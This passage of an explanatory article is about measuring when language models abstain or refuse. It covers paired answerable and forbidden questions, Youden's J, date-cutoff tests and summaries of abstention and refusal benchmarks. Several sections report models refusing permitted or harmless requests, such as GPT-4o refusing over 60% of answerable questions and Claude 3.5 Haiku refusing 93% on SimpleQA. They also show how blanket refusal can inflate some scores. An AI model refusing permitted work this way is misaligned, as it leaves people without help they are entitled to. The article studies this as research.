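| Blanket refuser | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
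| Selective model | 5% | 95% | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Model that ignores the cutoff | 95% | 5% | 95% | 0% | 5% |

The blanket refuser has the lowest leakage and the model that ignores the cutoff has the most correct answers. The selective model is the only one that does well on both. A single figure for this is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

**J = abstention rate on forbidden questions − abstention rate on permitted questions.**

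J is 0.85 for the selective model and 0 for the other two. Refusing at random can't raise J. For example, if the selective model refused half of all questions at random before considering the rest, its abstention rates would rise to 97.5% and 55%, and J would fall to 0.425. Ding and colleagues' results on event dates lack this control, so J can't be calculated for their trained models.

### What has to match

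The two sets of questions should differ only in whether the answer is permitted. Any other difference gives the model another way to pass, or makes a careful model look bad:

- **Wording.** If the forbidden questions state a cutoff and the answerable ones don't, a model that refuses whenever it sees a cutoff gets a perfect score.
- **Difficulty.** If the forbidden questions are about obscure events and the answerable ones about famous events, a model can pass by declining whatever it finds hard. If the answerable questions are harder, a careful model will seem to refuse too much.
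- **Topic.** A model that avoids questions about deaths will seem to respect the cutoff if only the forbidden questions involve them.

Using the same event in both versions controls for topic and most of the difficulty, but a model could still tell the versions apart by their cutoffs. If every version that permits an answer had a cutoff in 2025, a model could answer when the cutoff is recent and refuse when it is old. Each cutoff should therefore be used with some events before it and some after it. For example, a cutoff of 20 January 2012 permits a model to give the date of the Costa Concordia wreck, but not that of the Port Said stadium riot on 1 February.

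The gaps should vary too, so that a model can't get every permitted date right by answering "yesterday".

### Earlier paired tests and a recent result

Researchers used paired questions before anyone applied them to date cutoffs. BBQ, a 2022 social bias test, consists of questions about the people in a short passage. In one version, the passage doesn't give enough information to answer the question, so the right reply is that the answer is unknown. The other version adds a detail that makes the answer clear. A model that always replies "unknown" avoids every stereotype in the first version but gets the second wrong.

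XSTest, another early test, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous requests and 200 unsafe ones. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses only the 250 safe prompts to measure excessive refusal. That score has the opposite fault to a leakage rate, because a model that complies with every request gets a perfect score. The paper also has its own set of 1,539 prompt pairs and reports a separate refusal rate for each side.

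Excessive refusal remained common in 2026. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Each set repeats the same task with a different target protein. The first protein is human, the second comes from a dangerous germ, and the third is a toxin or comes from a tightly controlled pathogen. The researchers call the third group dual-use because the research could help or harm.

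The models' refusal rates on these 141 prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, but a high refusal rate didn't mean that a model refused the right requests. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, though it ranked only seventh on refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than earlier versions', and it was no better at detecting dual-use requests, which suggests that it refused more of the harmless requests.

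Weidener and colleagues checked that the three groups of prompts were similar in length and that no technical keyword appeared in only one group. But the example they print describes the dual-use target as a toxin and a "select agent", the US term for a controlled pathogen or toxin. A model could refuse because of those labels without recognizing the protein.

### Counting right and wrong abstentions

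*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, sorts every reply into one of five groups.

| The model should | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | N₁ | N₂ | N₃ |
| Abstain | n/a | N₄ | N₅ |

The next table applies their main rates to two of the invented models. The selective model has N₁ = 85, N₂ = 5, N₃ = 10, N₄ = 5 and N₅ = 95. The blanket refuser has N₃ = N₅ = 100, and its other values are zero.

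| Rate | Formula | Selective model | Blanket refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention accuracy | (N₁ + N₅) / all | 90% | 50% |
| Abstention precision | N₅ / (N₃ + N₅) | 90.5% | 50% |
| Abstention recall | N₅ / (N₂ + N₄ + N₅) | 90.5% | 100% |
| Over-conservativeness | N₃ / (N₁ + N₂ + N₃) | 10% | 100% |
| Coverage (answer rate) | (N₁ + N₂ + N₄) / all | 47.5% | 0% |
| Reliable accuracy | N₁ / (N₁ + N₂ + N₄) | 89.5% | undefined |

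Abstention accuracy and precision depend on the mix of questions. If 180 of the 200 questions were forbidden and each model behaved as before, the blanket refuser's abstention accuracy would rise to 90%, compared with 94% for the selective model. A test of mostly forbidden questions can therefore hide blanket refusal even if it includes some answerable ones. Over-conservativeness avoids this problem because it is measured only on questions the model should answer.

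Wen and colleagues also use an unusual formula for recall. They describe it as the share of cases in which a model abstains when it should, but they include N₂, the wrong answers to answerable questions, in the denominator. One justification is that a model should abstain if it would otherwise be wrong. By the same reasoning, some of the abstentions in N₃ were sensible too, yet precision counts them all as mistakes. For a cutoff test, N₅ / (N₄ + N₅) is a clearer measure, and it gives 95% for the selective model.

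N₄ also combines leaked dates with invented ones, which a cutoff test has to count separately.

### Changing the passage instead of the cutoff

When a question comes with a source passage, a tester can edit the passage to change whether the model should answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025; presented at EACL 2026) uses this method. It is unrelated to the biology test of the same name.

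They wrote 176 instructions for edits that introduce six kinds of defect, such as a contradiction, a missing fact or a false premise. A contradictory passage, for instance, might give a company's revenue as $10 million in one place and $12 million in another. Each kind comes in three strengths. A competent model should still be able to answer after a low-strength edit, but should refuse and identify the type of defect after a medium- or high-strength one.

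The answerable passages contain edits too, so a model can't pass by refusing whenever a text looks altered. Muhamed and colleagues also began with 100 questions that all the leading models they tested could answer from the original passage. Like the memorization check, this makes it less likely that a model refuses only because the question is hard.

Several language models wrote the edited versions, and the researchers kept only those that every model approved. This left 1,600 questions with a single passage and 1,506 with several documents. An expert checked 180 from each set and accepted 93.1% of the single-passage questions and 88.3% of the multi-document ones.

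Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy on single passages, at 73.0%. Its accuracy fell to 36.1% on several documents, where DeepSeek-R1 was best at 47.4%. A refusal counts as correct only if the model also names the right defect, so these figures understate how often models noticed that something was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4's lead on single passages deserves some caution because the model also graded the replies and helped write and check the questions.

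GPT-4o shows why the answerable versions are necessary. On single passages, it failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered, so its J was below 0.36. Models that missed fewer refusals tended to refuse more answerable questions (correlation −0.78). Much of the difference between models was therefore in how cautious they were rather than how well they distinguished sound passages from defective ones.

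### Whether a model refuses what it doesn't know

Refusing a permitted question is also sensible when the model would get the answer wrong. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how closely refusals follow this pattern with the Refusal Index, which is Spearman's rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of answering it wrongly. An index of 1 means that the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means there is no relationship.

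Nobody can observe these probabilities from a single reply, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index in three steps:

1. Ask every question and allow the model to refuse.
2. Ask the refused questions again, with an instruction that the model must answer.
3. Count how many of the refused questions and how many of the others the model gets wrong.

They then assume that a hidden tendency to refuse and a hidden tendency to err follow a joint normal distribution. They find the correlation ρ that best fits the counts and convert it with the formula

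**Refusal Index = (6 / π) × arcsin(ρ / 2).**

Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 questions and would get 50 of the 100 wrong if it had to answer them all. The index then depends on how many of the questions it would get wrong are among those it refuses.

| Refused questions that the model would get wrong | Refusal Index |
|---|---|
| 25 of 50 | 0 |
| 35 of 50 | 0.57 |
| 40 of 50 | 0.80 |
| 50 of 50 | 1 |

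The index is meant not to depend on how often a model refuses. To test this, the researchers gave models four prompts that encouraged different amounts of refusal. In the four models for which they report the variation, the standard deviation of the refusal rate was 17% to 47% of its average, compared with only 3% to 9% for the index.

Model rankings varied more across the eight test settings when based on the index than when based on the share of correct answers. Agreement between rankings was 0.47 for the index and 0.87 for the share of correct answers, where 1 means identical rankings. The index did better than the other measures only after the researchers statistically removed the effects of both accuracy and refusal rate.

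A model can have a high index without being useful. On SimpleQA, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest index of the 16 models, 0.52, but Haiku refused 93% of the questions and answered 2% correctly. If a model refuses everything, the index can't be estimated, because there are no answered questions to compare with the refused ones. The index therefore needs to appear beside the answer rate.

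The index would also give misleading results on forbidden questions. Pan and colleagues designed it for refusals that come from ignorance and warn that it may not suit other kinds. On the event-date task, a restrained model refuses to give dates it knows, and would probably give them correctly if a second prompt forced it to answer. The calculation would count these refusals as mistakes and lower the model's index. In a cutoff test, the index is useful only for the permitted questions.

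### Questions about time that have no answer

Researchers have also trained models to abstain on questions about dates and periods. *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, ICLR 2026) gives the example "Who was the spouse of Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967?" The actress wasn't married then, so the right reply is "No Answer", but GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre. This differs from abstaining because of a cutoff, where an answer exists but the model isn't allowed to use it.

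They used TimeQA, a set of questions with source texts, in which some questions have an answer and others don't. They first trained small models on worked reasoning, then used reinforcement learning. Apart from a bonus for the right format, the reward is:

- 1 for "No Answer" when there is no answer
- up to 2 for an answer that matches the correct one
- 0 for abstaining on an answerable question or answering an unanswerable one.

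A model that always abstains gets no reward on the answerable questions, so training on this mixture rewards distinguishing them from the rest.

After this training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave exactly correct answers more often than GPT-4o, by 3.46 percentage points on the easier questions and 5.80 on the harder ones. Its rate of correct abstention was 20% higher than a version trained only on worked examples. However, Zhou and colleagues found that both kinds of training could make models overconfident, and that accuracy and abstention traded off against each other.

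Exact-match scores can also hide blanket refusal if they count a correct "No Answer" as a match. A model that always abstains would then get a score equal to the share of questions that have no answer. Before training, and without the source text, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 11.13% on the easier questions, while the much larger Qwen2.5-7B scored 8.16%. The smaller model could have scored higher by using "No Answer" often, but confirming this would require separate results for questions with and without answers.

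### Scoring the explanation for a refusal

Even when a question has no correct answer, there can be a correct explanation of why. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) use such explanations as a quality target. In one example, the model must find x² + y, but the question never defines y. A good reply says "I don't know" and points out that y is missing. A reply that asks for some other detail is less useful, although both are refusals.

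Their training reward depends on the kind of question:

| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | n/a |
| Wrong answer, or any answer to an unanswerable question | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with the wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |

The model can also earn 1 point for using the right format. A second model judges whether each explanation is right by comparing it with a reference explanation.

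About 70% of the training questions have answers, so a model that refused everything would average between −0.61 and −0.40 points per question before the format reward. It would score higher by giving a wrong answer every time. The rule therefore strongly discourages blanket refusal, but it also encourages guessing on answerable questions.

Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and tested it on about 2,900 questions.

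| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused with the right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Abstain-R1 with no penalty for needless refusal | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
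| DeepSeek-V3, for comparison | 77.8% | 10.9% | 58.4% | 50.1% |

Before training, the model refused answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones, so its J was −0.09. Training raised J to 0.48, a clear sign that the model became more selective. DeepSeek-V3, which is far larger and had no such training, also has a J of about 0.48.

The version without a penalty refused more unanswerable questions and explained more of its refusals correctly, but it also refused more than a third of the answerable questions. A scorer who looked only at the unanswerable questions would have preferred it.

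Learning to abstain lowered accuracy on answerable questions. The version trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, about 10 points more than Abstain-R1. Liang and colleagues conclude that the gains don't come at the expense of answerable questions, but that is true only in comparison with the original model.

Part of their evidence has the same weakness as a leakage rate. On SelfAware, a separate test, they report that the refusal rate on unanswerable questions rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, but they give no rate for answerable questions. The rise could therefore reflect better judgement or simply more refusal overall.

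Explanations would be harder to use with a date cutoff. If a model with a cutoff of 6 January 2012 is asked when the Costa Concordia ran aground and replies "That happens next week," it has leaked. It would be allowed to say that nobody has reported such an accident by that date. But a model could learn to say this in reply to nearly any question about when an event happened. The scorer would need to check explanations for leaks and still include matched answerable questions, where that stock reply would be false.

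### Why a particular abstention stays unexplained

Good results on matched questions show that a model is selective in general, but not why it abstained on a particular forbidden question. The selective model in the first example abstained on 95 forbidden questions and 10 permitted ones. If doubt or general caution leads it to abstain equally often in both sets, about 10 of the 95 abstentions had nothing to do with the cutoff, but the comparison doesn't show which ones.

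To test a single event, a scorer can ask both versions many times. If the model nearly always abstains with the earlier cutoff and nearly always gives the date with the later one, the cutoff caused the difference. The model may still have learned this behavior from training examples about that event instead of learning to compare dates in general, so the test should use events that were not in the training data.

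A selective model may also withhold answers it could properly give. The 10 abstentions on permitted questions are probably examples, since the model gave those dates in the memorization check. Scoring would miss other cases. For example, a model asked a week before an election who will win could offer a forecast based on the polls. If it says "I don't know", a test that treats abstention as correct counts the reply as a success. The matched question wouldn't reveal the excessive caution either, because its cutoff is after the election and it asks only for the known result. To detect this caution, a scorer would have to keep the earlier cutoff and ask for a forecast.
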